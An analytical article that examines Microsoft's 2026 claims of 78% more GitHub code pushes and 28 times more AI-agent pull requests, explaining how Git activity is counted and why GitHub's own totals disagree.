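# Microsoft's 2026 report on GitHub activity: 78% more code pushes and 28 times more pull requests by AI agents

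## What GitHub records, and who wrote the report

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code and propose changes to one another's projects. In October 2025 it had more than 180 million users and 630 million software projects, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). In May 2026 its owner, Microsoft, published *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), a report on how many people use generative AI. In the few pages on programming, Microsoft reported that code uploads to GitHub had risen 78% in a year and that proposed changes associated with AI agents had grown 28-fold in ten months. It concluded that software development offers the clearest sign of AI's near-term economic impact.

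That conclusion is broad. A count of uploads measures activity on a website, not whether a project accepts the code, whether the project becomes software that people use, or whether that software earns or saves anybody money. Judging what the figures support requires some knowledge of what GitHub counts while a change moves from a programmer's computer into a project.

### One bug fix, step by step

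Suppose a calendar program leaves out 29 February. Its code is kept in a repository, which is a project's folder of files together with the full history of changes to them. Anyone can read a public repository, but only the owner and people the owner has chosen can see a private one. Most company code is in private repositories. To fix the bug, a programmer copies the repository to her own computer, starts a branch (a parallel version she can change without affecting the main one), and corrects two lines.

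Then she makes a commit, which saves the correction as one entry in the project's history. Git, the change-tracking program that GitHub is built on, gives the entry a unique identifier and records who made the change and when, according to GitHub's glossary. A commit can contain one changed character or changes to hundreds of files. GitHub hasn't counted anything yet, because the commit exists only on her computer.

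She then pushes her changes, which uploads them to GitHub's server. The 78% figure is the increase in these pushes. GitHub publishes its own quarterly statistics, the Innovation Graph, for which GitHub's *Git pushes* defines the metric as the number of times developers uploaded code and notes that a single push may contain several commits. An edit made on GitHub's website automatically creates a push, so correcting a spelling mistake in the browser adds as much to the count as uploading a month's work at once.

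The push doesn't change the main version of the calendar program. To get her fix into it, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add a set of changes to a repository. Other people can now comment on the changes line by line while automated checks, such as tests, run on them. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this stage as a conversation around the code. The maintainer, who runs the project and decides what goes into it, might ask for a test that covers leap years. The programmer writes one, commits it and pushes again, so there are now two pushes but still one pull request.

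If the maintainer is satisfied, he merges the pull request, which makes its changes part of the project. He may also refuse it or never get round to it. A merge adds one to GitHub's count of merged pull requests, but the calendar's users will still be missing 29 February until the project publishes a new release and they install it.

Microsoft confused pull requests with pulling when it explained merged pull requests as a measure of how often people download code from a shared repository. Pulling means fetching changes from the server into one's own copy. A pull request asks a maintainer to accept changes into the repository. Microsoft's chart is labeled "agentic pull requests", so the error seems to be in the explanation and not in the data.

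### How the same work gives different counts

The leap-year fix took two commits, two pushes and one pull request. On a bigger job, the counts can differ much more. For example, a programmer could send the same ten commits in different ways.

| What the programmer does with ten commits | Commits | Pushes | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads them all at once to the main version | 10 | 1 | 0 |
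| Uploads each one as she finishes it, to the main version | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Uploads them all at once to a branch and opens a pull request | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Uploads each one as she finishes it to a branch and opens a pull request | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Uploads each one to its own branch and opens a pull request for each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two rows contain no pull request because a programmer with the right permissions can push directly to the main version, as people who work alone often do. The commit count is also less reliable than it looks, because a maintainer can "squash" a pull request, combining its ten commits into a single entry in the main version's history.

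A rise in pushes can therefore come from more programming or from uploading the same amount of work more often. Developers do seem to be uploading more often. Cassidy Williams, who directs developer advocacy at GitHub, wrote in *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* that small, frequent commits are becoming the norm and that developers push constantly instead of waiting until the work is ready. She gave no figures on the size of commits, so this is an insider's impression rather than a measurement. Her article also uses "pushes" and "commits" interchangeably, since the 986 million "code pushes" in the headline are 986 million commits in the text. If some pushes contained several commits, there were fewer than 986 million pushes.

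### From suggesting a line to opening a pull request

Programmers using the first widely used AI programming tools still carried out this whole sequence themselves. The original GitHub Copilot ran inside the programmer's editor and suggested the next line or few lines, which she could accept or ignore. She still ran the tests, made the commit, pushed it and opened the pull request, so any rise in GitHub's counts came from her getting more work done.

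A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps. The programmer describes the task in ordinary language, such as "The calendar leaves out 29 February. Find out why and fix it." A language model takes this description and produces an instruction, such as to search the files for a word, open a file, replace a line or run the tests. Other software executes the instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. If a test fails, the model can use the result to try again. This process repeats until the model marks the task as finished, or the programmer or a preset limit stops it.

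Committing, pushing and opening a pull request are also commands of this kind. An agent with permission to write to the repository can issue them without anyone typing them, and the maintainer then receives the pull request much as if a colleague had sent it. The name it appears under depends on the set-up. GitHub lets an application act under its own identity or on behalf of a user, and in the second case the site shows the action as the user's, via the application. A programmer can also open the pull request herself using the agent's edits, and a count of agents' pull requests may then miss it.

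Microsoft names three products in its report. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent, which programmers typically run from the command line on their own computers. Codex is OpenAI's agent, which works either on the programmer's machine or on OpenAI's servers. GitHub Copilot's coding agent works on GitHub itself, where a user assigns it a task and gets back a pull request. GitHub took it from demonstration to general release in 2025. It created more than a million pull requests between May and September of that year, according to GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse* (2025).

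The first two products got new models shortly before or during the quarter Microsoft measured. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI released three Codex models between 19 November 2025 and February 2026. Microsoft links the growth on GitHub to these releases.

### The AI Diffusion series and its main measure

The report is part of a series from the AI Economy Institute, which Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes as the company's "flagship think tank". The usage data come from another Microsoft unit, the AI for Good Lab. The first report in the series came out in November 2025, and Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) presented it as a guide for policymakers to where AI is being developed and used. A second edition covered the last six months of 2025. The report with the GitHub figures is dated 7 May 2026 on its web page, Microsoft's *Global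 AI Diffusion Index* (2026).

All the editions rest on an estimate of how many people use AI: the share of the population aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Nobody can observe this directly for the whole world. Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company unless their users opt out, and scales it up. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method as a product of three quantities:

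AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

For the first quantity, they look for visits to a list of AI sites, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. They exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in the month, because people who rarely use the computer would lower the AI share. In countries where unusually few users share their data, they blend the national figure with the global average. For example, if a country's opt-in rate is half the global average, the national figure and the global figure are weighted equally.

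The other two quantities account for people whom Windows telemetry misses. Misra and colleagues estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person from active Windows devices and Windows's market share, then put the result on a scale that starts at 0.1. For phones, they take each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic and assume that AI use splits the same way. They then subtract an estimate of the people counted twice. If 20% of a population used AI on a desktop and 20% on a phone, the sum would be 40%. Assuming the two are independent, 20% × 20%, or 4%, would use both, leaving a final share of 36%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this method may overstate the total slightly, because people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, which would make the true overlap larger. They also acknowledge that their assumptions about phones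 are difficult to validate.

The method put AI use at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 and 16.3% in the second. National figures ranged from below 6% in Cambodia to 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, with the United States at 31.3%. Microsoft's next edition, published on 21 September 2026, put the world figure at 18.8% for the second quarter, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share grew steadily by about a percentage point or a little more from one edition to the next, a far smaller increase than the 28-fold rise in pull requests by AI agents.

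### Where the GitHub figures come from

The GitHub figures are compatible with the user share despite the gap, because they come from a different source and measure something different. The user share counts each person once, however much they use AI, while GitHub's figures count events. If a programmer who already used a chatbot every day now has an agent open fifty pull requests a month, the number of pull requests rises but the user share stays the same. The user share also can't exceed 100%, while the number of pull requests has no upper limit.

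The user share is extrapolated from a sample, with adjustments at each stage. A count of pushes needs no scaling for phones or population, since every push to GitHub passes through GitHub's own servers. In that respect the GitHub figures are more reliable, but they are less well documented. For the user share, Microsoft refers readers to the technical paper and a public dataset, and cautions that the measure is imperfect. The charts of GitHub activity are credited "Source: GitHub", with no explanation of the method. The techniques in the paper by Misra and colleagues, including the 90-minute threshold and the overlap correction, do not apply to the GitHub figures.

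Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018 and sells Copilot. It therefore supplied the data, interpreted it and earns money from one of the products whose growth it describes. It also chose which activity to chart and what to call a sign of economic impact. This does not mean the counts are false, and Microsoft credits two competitors' agents alongside its own. But outsiders have limited means of checking the counts. According to GitHub's *Methodology*, the Innovation Graph includes only public activity, and independent researchers can examine only the repositories open to them. For private repositories across the whole site, they depend on the numbers that GitHub and Microsoft choose to release.

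## The report's figures on code, one by one

Microsoft gives four growth figures for GitHub in the May 2026 report, alongside statistics on programmers' employment. It provides the underlying counts for all of them except the figure for Japan, which is only a percentage. The last column of the table adds a doubling time, the number of months each count would take to double at the same growth rate.

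| What Microsoft counted | Start | End | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes worldwide | 213 million (Q1 2025) | 380 million (Q1 2026) | +78% in 12 months | 14 months |
| New repositories worldwide | 14.7 million (Q1 2025) | 21.3 million (Q1 2026) | +45% in 12 months | 22 months |
| Pull requests associated with AI agents | 83,000 (May 2025) | 2.3 million (March 2026) | 28 times in 10 months | 2 months |
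| Pushes from Japan | no figure | no figure | +129% in 12 months | 10 months |

The doubling time is the length of the period times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Pushes grew by a factor of 380/213, or 1.78, in 12 months, so their doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.579 = 14.4 months. Agents' pull requests grew by a factor of 2.3 million/83,000, or 27.7 (which Microsoft rounds to 28), in 10 months, so theirs is 10 × 0.693 / 3.32 = 2.1 months. On average, pushes rose by about 5% a month and agents' pull requests by about 39%.

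The two headline numbers are hard to compare because Microsoft states them in different forms and measures them over different periods. Pushes rose 78%, while agents' pull requests, at 28 times as many, rose about 2,700%. Microsoft compares pushes in the same quarter of two successive years, which cancels out any seasonal pattern. For agents' pull requests, it compares two single months that are ten months apart. Calling the 28-fold rise a year's growth therefore understates the pace, since two more months at the same rate would have made it about 54-fold.

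### A small starting point

The 28-fold increase is so large partly because the count started low. In May 2025, agents made 83,000 pull requests on a site that had received 213 million pushes in the previous quarter. GitHub's own count for Copilot's coding agent begins in the same month, so at least one of the main products was near the start of its life. By March 2026, the monthly total had risen by about 2.2 million. The same increase would have multiplied a starting total of 500,000 by 5.4 and raised one of 10 million by 22%.

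The low base inflated the 28-fold multiple but doesn't fully explain it, and the rise was still large in absolute terms. Microsoft counted about 74,000 pull requests by agents a day in March 2026, each of which somebody may have to review. Growth also stayed fast from that higher level. GitHub later counted 110 million pull requests begun by agents in September 2026, roughly six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). GitHub's count for March is much larger than Microsoft's, but a sixfold rise in six months still means the number doubled about every 2.3 months.

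### More uploads, but how much more code?

Microsoft cites the rise in pushes as evidence of a "dramatic increase in production of software code" during the quarter. But a push is one upload, whatever its size. If the average push shrank by 44% over the year, 78% more pushes would contain about as much code as before. If the average push grew, which is possible because an agent can write thousands of lines and upload them at once, the amount of code rose by more than 78%. Microsoft published no count of lines or files changed, so readers can't tell from its figures which happened. More code isn't always the aim, either, and a push that deletes a thousand unnecessary lines counts the same as one that adds them.

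The count of new repositories has a similar weakness, because creating a repository takes a single command and it may contain a commercial product, a student's homework or nothing at all. Juan Lavista Ferres, the Microsoft chief data scientist whose team produced the report, took the growth in repositories as clear evidence of higher productivity when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, interviewed him for Tools and Weapons' *Special Edition*. He also said that people now build a whole prototype where they would once have written a specification, a document describing what the software should do. That may well be a better way to work, but it means that some of the new repositories replace documents and were never meant to become finished software.

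Pushes grew faster than the number of new repositories. There were 14.5 pushes for every new repository in the first quarter of 2025 and 17.8 a year later. This ratio doesn't measure the activity of a typical new project, because people also push to older repositories.

### "Production" and "merged"

Microsoft uses the word "production" in its everyday sense of making something. To programmers, code is "in production" when it runs in the live product that customers use, as opposed to on a programmer's own machine or a test server. Neither the report nor the blog post announcing it, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), claims that generative AI moved into production software work in the first quarter of 2026. The blog post gives only the 78% figure, with the same phrase about the production of code.

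Microsoft comes closest to a claim about live software when it says in the report, without giving figures, that AI is cutting the time needed to bring new applications and features to market, and that ideas have never turned into "shippable code" (code ready for release) so quickly. Both statements may be true, but the number of pushes is poor evidence for them, because GitHub records a push in the same way whether or not the code ever goes live.

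*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that successive generations of AI tools together led to 180% more commits but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On those estimates, treating growth in code pushes as growth in released software would greatly overstate how much more software is being released.

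It is unclear whether Microsoft counted all pull requests by agents or only merged ones. In the text, it writes that *merged* pull requests associated with agents have grown "more than 28x since June 2025". The chart on the next page shows 83,000 "agentic pull requests" in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, with no mention of merging. One of the chart's headings calls them "Git pulls", which repeats the text's confusion of pull requests with downloading.

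The dates are consistent if "since June" means growth from the end of May onward. If the phrase is read literally, with June as the baseline, a 28-fold rise would require a June count of about 82,000, which would mean no growth between May and June.

One sentence in the report describes the 2.3 million pull requests as "merged", but it is unclear whether they all were. If they were, people accepted that many changes into their projects in one month, and agents must have opened more than that. If the figure covers every pull request opened, it includes an unknown number that maintainers refused or ignored. The growth rate could also differ. If agents opened 28 times as many pull requests but the share merged fell from 80% to 40% (invented shares, for illustration), merged pull requests would have grown only 14-fold. Since the sentence that says "merged" also misdefines pull requests, it seems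 safer to follow the chart and treat the 2.3 million as pull requests whose outcome is not stated.

News outlets repeated some of these problems and added a few more. iAfrica combined the text with the chart and reported that merged pull requests had risen from about 83,000 to 2.3 million, a claim Microsoft does not explicitly make. IT-Online reported an increase of more than 28 times without giving the starting count or the period. Because it had just described the growth in pushes "over the past year", readers could assume that the multiple covered a year too. CoinGeek repeated the 78% as a rise in code production. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* also left out the starting count, but called the rise a sign of increased coding activity, which is closer to what a push count measures than Microsoft's phrase.

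### The case that new models caused the rise

Microsoft traces the growth to the Claude and Codex models released between November 2025 and February 2026, and cites test results to show that they were better at long tasks. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex, the last of them, scored about 77% on Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs done through the command line. Microsoft argues that better models let agents write, test and debug code with little human input, and let people who don't program build software by describing it, so more code reaches GitHub.

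Microsoft links the growth to AI with varying confidence. It introduces the rise in pushes with "As a result", and in a heading it credits the new models with "driving a step-change". For new repositories, it says only that the trend "aligns with" AI-assisted development. All three worldwide charts have the same note beside the latest growth, "Agentic workflow adoption accelerates", but only the pull request chart separates agents' activity from everyone else's. On the other two, the note is Microsoft's interpretation of a total that includes all users.

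In the Tools and Weapons interview, Lavista Ferres compared December 2025 with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He said that he stopped needing to write code in a programming language that December, and that his team then looked at GitHub's data to see whether this moment was "being translated into code".

Comparing two quarters a year apart is an imprecise way to measure the new models' effect. The 78% includes growth between the first quarter of 2025 and mid-November, which the new models could not have caused, and either a sudden jump or a steady climb could produce the same figure. Measuring the effect would require at least the figure for the last quarter of 2025, which Microsoft plots but doesn't state or discuss.

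A related measure does point to a sudden acceleration. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) covers pushes and pull requests that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. These rose 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, the second-fastest quarterly growth since 2020. The third-fastest was 9%, in early 2023, so no quarter of 2025 can have exceeded about 9%. One would expect such a jump if something important changed around the turn of the year.

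GitHub doesn't break the 2026 increase down into agents and people, so it's unclear how much of it came from agents. Activity has also grown quickly without them. The fastest growth in the series, 21%, was in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home and coding agents were years away. On a smaller scale, GitHub links a surge in Syria from late 2025 to its decision to widen access after sanctions were relaxed, which let more people use the site.

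Agents' pull requests were already rising before the new models came out. GitHub's annual review for 2025 reported more than a million from Copilot's agent alone between May and September. That is an average of at least 200,000 a month, more than twice Microsoft's May figure for all agents. The comparison is rough because the two counts may use different definitions, but it suggests that the 28-fold rise began with the launch and spread of the products, and that the winter's models sped it up.

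### New users and earlier growth

GitHub added 36 million developers in the year to August 2025, an increase of about 25%, and reached more than 180 million, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025). If membership kept growing at that rate and new users pushed as often as existing ones, new users alone would have raised pushes by 25%. Pushes per user would then have grown by about 42%, since 1.78 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 1.42. New users probably push less than established ones, so 25% is likely to be too high an estimate of their contribution.

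New users and AI aren't entirely separate explanations, because some people may have joined GitHub after an AI tool let them build their first program. Microsoft explicitly includes non-developers among those now "vibe coding", or making software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Microsoft's explanation applies to an accountant who signs up to store an app that Claude wrote for her, but not to a student who signs up for a programming course, and the membership figures don't distinguish between them.

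GitHub was also growing before the agents in Microsoft's chart could have had much effect. In its first release of 2025, GitHub (2025) reported that the number of developers in India had more than quadrupled in five years. How much of the increase in pushes can be attributed to AI depends on how many there would have been in early 2026 without the new tools. If pushes had grown 20% anyway, there would have been 256 million, leaving 124 million to explain. If they had grown 40%, there would have been 298 million, leaving 82 million. Microsoft offers no such estimate, and in effect invites readers to attribute the whole increase of 167 million to AI.

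Microsoft connects the 129% growth in pushes in Japan to models' improved Japanese. The share of working-age people in Japan who use AI rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026, so both measures grew by more than the world average. But one country can't establish the connection. Microsoft found an even larger relative increase in AI users in South Korea, 43% against Japan's 34%, and also links adoption there to better language support, but it gives no figure for South Korean pushes. Because the report doesn't compare the growth in pushes in all the countries where models' command of the language improved with the growth in countries where it didn't, readers can't tell whether Japan fits a pattern or is just a striking example.

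Studies of individual programmers provide better evidence that AI tools increase coding activity. Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study, which compares people before and after they adopt a tool with similar people who have not adopted it. A general rise in GitHub's popularity affects both groups, so the comparison largely cancels it out. The estimated increases in commits are large, so Microsoft is probably right about the direction of the effect. These estimates alone aren't enough to work out how much of the 78% is due to AI, which also depends on how many users adopted the tools, when they did so and how active they were beforehand.

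### How much the counted pull requests can explain

Another check on Microsoft's interpretation is whether the pull requests it attributes to agents could account for the 167 million additional pushes. Microsoft gives the number of these pull requests for March 2026 but not for January or February. If the number grew at a steady 39% a month, the total for the quarter was about 5.1 million. The number of pushes behind each pull request is unknown, so the following table shows results for several possible values. These results are illustrations, not estimates, and they assume that both counts cover the same repositories.

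| Assumed pushes per agent pull request | Resulting pushes in the quarter | Share of the 167 million increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 3% |
| 5 | 26 million | 15% |
| 10 | 51 million | 31% |
| 33 | 168 million | about 100% |

An agent that uploads its work once, then twice more after a reviewer's comments, makes three pushes. Thirty-three pushes would be a lot for a typical pull request. Even if January and February had matched March, for a total of 6.9 million pull requests in the quarter, it would still take 24 pushes per pull request to account for the whole increase. The agents' pull requests that Microsoft counted therefore probably explain only a small part of the growth in pushes.

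Most of the rest could still come from AI, because the count of agents' pull requests misses code that an agent writes but a programmer pushes, and code that an agent pushes straight to the main version. Microsoft acknowledges that the count "captures only a fraction of total AI-augmented activity", but calls it a useful proxy for the growth of AI-driven coding.

The caveat makes the small share in the table compatible with Microsoft's argument, but it also makes the 28-fold figure a weaker measure of growth in agents' activity. Identifiable pull requests track the total only if they remain a roughly constant share of it. Suppose agents opened 830,000 pull requests in May 2025, of which Microsoft could identify 10%, and 8.3 million in March 2026, of which it could identify 28%. The chart would show the same rise from 83,000 to 2.3 million, although agents' activity had grown only tenfold.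 If programmers had instead become more likely to submit agents' work under their own names, the true growth would exceed 28-fold.

Microsoft doesn't estimate the fraction or say which repositories its charts cover. The push chart starts in 2020, as does GitHub's Innovation Graph, which covers only public repositories, so the worldwide total may have the same limit. A limit like this would help explain why 380 million pushes in a quarter is so far below the 17.9 billion that, according to EconoTimes, GitHub later reported for the year to September 2026.

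## GitHub's other counts, and why they disagree

The 380 million pushes in Microsoft's report and the 17.9 billion in GitHub's next annual review both measure code uploaded to GitHub. The second figure is 47 times the first, and only a factor of 4 comes from covering a year instead of a quarter. GitHub and its executives published several other totals between the two, and some totals differ more than tenfold for nearly the same months. Most of the disagreement seems to come from whether the totals include private repositories and whether they count pushes or commits.

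GitHub published its annual review, Octoverse, in October 2025, with figures for the twelve months to August. In early April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, posted a weekly commit count, which Willison (2026) quotes. Daigle later spoke to the podcast AI & I at Microsoft's Build conference, and the podcast's notes list 17 million pull requests by agents in March. At the end of April Vlad Fedorov, the chief technology officer, gave three monthly peaks in a GitHub post apologizing for outages. GitHub published the next Octoverse on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reported its main figures and some of its definitions.

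| Statement | Period | Figures | Repositories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octoverse, October 2025 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 986 million "commits" (+25%); 43.2 million merges a month (+23%) | Public only, unless noted |
| Daigle, April 2026 | One week | 275 million commits | Not stated |
| Daigle, at Microsoft Build | March 2026 | 17 million pull requests by agents | Not stated |
| Fedorov, April 2026 | Peak month | 90 million merges; 1.4 billion commits; 20 million new repositories | Not stated |
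| Octoverse, October 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | 17.9 billion pushes; 34.3 billion commits; 1.3 billion merges | Generally public and private |
| Octoverse, October 2026 | September 2026 | 110 million pull requests begun by agents, over 40% of the total (17% in March) | Generally public and private |

### Public work and private work

According to its method notes, GitHub's 2025 review covers only public activity unless otherwise noted, and excludes bots where GitHub could identify them. GitHub counted 4.97 billion contributions to private repositories in 2025 and 1.12 billion to public ones, so public work made up about 18.5% of the total. Contributions include pushes, new pull requests, reviews and comments. If pushes split the same way, a site-wide count should be about 5.4 times as large as a public one.

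Microsoft's push figures look like GitHub's public ones. Microsoft counted 213 million pushes in the first quarter of 2025, or 71 million a month. In GitHub's 2025 review, the average is 82 million a month, with more than 90 million by May 2025 and nearly 100 million in August. Since pushes were rising that fast, 71 million a month is about right for the first quarter.

The figure for the whole site is far higher. 新智元's *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026), citing GitHub's engineers, reports that monthly pushes rose from 690 million to 3.35 billion. The article doesn't date the 690 million, but the figure appears among comparisons of September 2026 with a year earlier, so it probably refers to September 2025. Uploads can't plausibly have jumped sevenfold between August and September of that year, so GitHub must have widened the count.

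New repositories are a better test of whether Microsoft counted only public activity, because their public share is much larger than that of pushes. According to GitHub's 2025 review, public repositories grew from 330 million to 395 million, or about 16 million a quarter, while all repositories grew by 121 million, or about 30 million a quarter. Microsoft counted 14.7 million new repositories in the first quarter of 2025, which is close to the public figure and half the total. A public-only count therefore explains why Microsoft's number is about half of GitHub's for repositories but only about a seventh for pushes. A sample of all activity on the site would probably have produced similar ratios for both.

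Two comparisons that don't involve Microsoft fit the same pattern. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* cites an outside count of 57.8 million public commits in the week of 16 March 2026, while Daigle's figure about two weeks later was 275 million a week. GitHub's 2025 review reports that public projects used 11.5 billion minutes of GitHub Actions, the service that runs tests and other automated jobs. That is 221 million minutes a week, while Daigle's total for 2025 was 1 billion a week.

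| Measure | Narrower count | Wider count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in a month, August or September 2025 | Nearly 100 million (GitHub's 2025 review) | 690 million (新智元) | 7 |
| New repositories in a quarter, 2025 | 14.7 million (Microsoft) | 30 million (GitHub's 2025 review) | 2 |
| Commits in a week, spring 2026 | 57.8 million (Conffab) | 275 million (Daigle) | 5 |
| Minutes of automated jobs in a week, 2025 | 221 million (GitHub's 2025 review) | 1 billion (Daigle) | 5 |
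| Agents' pull requests, March 2026 | 2.3 million (Microsoft) | 17 million (Daigle) | 7 |

The last row shows the largest discrepancy in the figures on agents. Scope alone could explain it, since Daigle's 17 million is 7.4 times Microsoft's 2.3 million, close to the ratio for pushes. The counts may also differ because Microsoft included only merged pull requests, or because GitHub looked for more than the three products Microsoft names. Agents may also divide their work between public and private repositories differently from people.

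The wider count of agents' pull requests also rose more slowly, at least over the period for which figures exist. Claw Times (2026), which got its figures from The Information through another site, reports roughly 4 million in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026. The number doubled every 2.9 months, compared with every 2.1 months in Microsoft's figures. But Microsoft's period also includes the summer of 2025, when the products were new and the count was rising from almost nothing.

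GitHub's Innovation Graph, which counts only public pushes, would be a natural source for Microsoft's push chart. GitHub updates the graph with a delay of one quarter, so the figures for early 2026 came out after Microsoft's report of 7 May, but Microsoft owns GitHub and could have obtained them earlier.

It is still unclear whether the 213 million and 380 million come from the graph. One could check by adding up the graph's pushes for every economy in each of the two quarters. A small mismatch would not rule out the graph as the source, because GitHub leaves out any economy where fewer than 100 developers pushed code. GitHub also charts the European Union as one economy, so adding both the EU and its member states would count those states' pushes twice.

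If Microsoft's figures cover only public activity, they are roughly consistent with the 2026 review. The review's 17.9 billion pushes average 4.5 billion a quarter, about twelve times Microsoft's 380 million. Multiplying 380 million by seven to include private work gives about 2.7 billion. Growth plausibly explains the remaining factor of 1.7, since the review's year runs on to September 2026, when GitHub received 3.35 billion pushes that month.

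It would also mean that open-source projects, hobby programs and students' exercises accounted for most of the 78% rise, and that the rise excluded most of the software companies pay people to write. Companies do pay for some open-source work, and agents may well have spread just as fast in private repositories. But Microsoft would still have based a conclusion about the economy on the part of GitHub with the least company work.

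### From 1 billion commits to 14 billion

Daigle wrote in April 2026 that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025. He added that 275 million a week would bring the 2026 total to 14 billion if growth stayed linear, though he didn't expect it to. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) treated the two totals as a growth rate, and the notes to Daigle's podcast interview describe them as an "explosion" caused by more people and their agents.

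Daigle's totals for 2025 and 2026 almost certainly count different things. The 1 billion for 2025 appears to be the 986 million from GitHub's 2025 review. GitHub called these commits, but the review's table of monthly averages lists 82.19 million "code pushes", or 986 million a year. So the 2025 figure seems to be a count of pushes to public repositories. The 2026 figure is a count of commits, and it seems to include private repositories because it is about five times the outside count of public commits.

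GitHub's 2026 totals work out at 1.9 commits per push, and in late summer 2025 the site-wide count of pushes was about 7 times the public count. Switching from public pushes to all commits would therefore multiply the total by about 13 (1.9 × 7), turning 1 billion into 13 billion with no increase in the amount of code written.

GitHub's own revision supports this. GitHub recalculated earlier years for the 2026 review, and Rojas reported a new total of 12.9 billion commits for the previous year, compared with 986 million in the 2025 review for almost the same twelve months. The monthly figures differ in the same way. According to EconoTimes, GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold rise. Those ratios imply between 1.2 billion and 1.5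 billion commits in September 2025, but in the 2025 review GitHub had called nearly 100 million in August a record.

Measures whose definitions probably stayed the same show much slower growth. In the post with the commit figures, Daigle wrote that GitHub Actions usage had risen from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in a week that wasn't yet over. Merges rose from an average of 43.2 million a month in the 2025 review to Fedorov's peak of 90 million. In the outside count that Conffab relays, public commits rose from 27.7 million in the week of 29 September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March. All three roughly doubled. If commits across the whole site also doubled, the figure to compare with Daigle's 14 billion would be about 7 billion rather than 1 billion.

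GitHub's data on server load also fit poorly with 14-fold growth. Fedorov's post included charts with steep curves but no vertical axis. Gergely obtained the underlying numbers from GitHub and reported in *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that load had risen about 3.5 times in two years, with a good part of the increase in recent months. Load isn't the same as the number of commits, but it would be odd for commits to grow 14-fold in one year while load grew so much less in two. Fedorov's plan to design for 30 times the current scale, which is sometimes cited beside these numbers, is a capacity target and not a measurement of activity.

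### A mismatch that remains

Private repositories and the confusion of pushes with commits explain only part of the disagreement. GitHub's revised total of 12.9 billion commits is well above the 7 billion suggested by a doubling. It averages 1.08 billion a month, and September 2025 was above that average. If that total is right, Fedorov's record of 1.4 billion, after what he described as months of sharp acceleration, would be little or no higher than the September 2025 level. It is hard to see how commits across the site could have grown so little while public commits and Actions minutes doubled.

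The annual total raises the same difficulty. If no month from October 2025 to April 2026 exceeded 1.4 billion commits, those seven months contributed at most 9.8 billion of the 34.3 billion in the 2026 review. The five months from May to September would then have had to average at least 4.9 billion, 3.5 times the record Fedorov had just announced. This is possible, since GitHub says activity picked up around June, but it would require a very abrupt jump in commits.

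A likelier explanation is that the 2026 review includes commits that Daigle and Fedorov left out. These may have come from automated accounts, but that is a guess. GitHub filtered identifiable bots out of its 2025 review and may have treated them differently the next year. The merge counts don't conflict in the same way. At no more than 90 million merges a month, the first seven months would leave at least 670 million for the last five, or 134 million a month, which is a believable continuation of the trend.

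The World Intellectual Property Organization has published another total for 2025. Xu, Zamora and colleagues (2026) worked with GitHub and reported close to 5 billion commits to public projects, excluding automated activity, in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*. That is about five times the public figure in GitHub's 2025 review.

The reason may be their definition, which adds up the "commit pushes" that public projects in each economy send and receive. If a commit from a programmer in Brazil to an American project counts once as sent from Brazil and once as received in the United States, and domestic commits also count as both sent and received, the world total counts every commit twice. Half of 5 billion is 2.5 billion commits, which at 1.9 commits per push would be 1.3 billion pushes. That is reasonably close to GitHub's 986 million for a year that ended four months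 earlier. The definition is too brief to confirm that the count works this way.

The growth rate in this series is more useful than its level, because Xu and colleagues use the same definition from 2019 to 2025. They found that growth in commits averaged nearly 19% a year, compared with 25% in GitHub's 2025 review. Growth at those rates would account for a quarter to a third of the rise in pushes that Microsoft reported. Some of that earlier growth may also have come from AI, since the 2025 figures include a year when many programmers already used Copilot or a chatbot.

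### Growth on matching definitions

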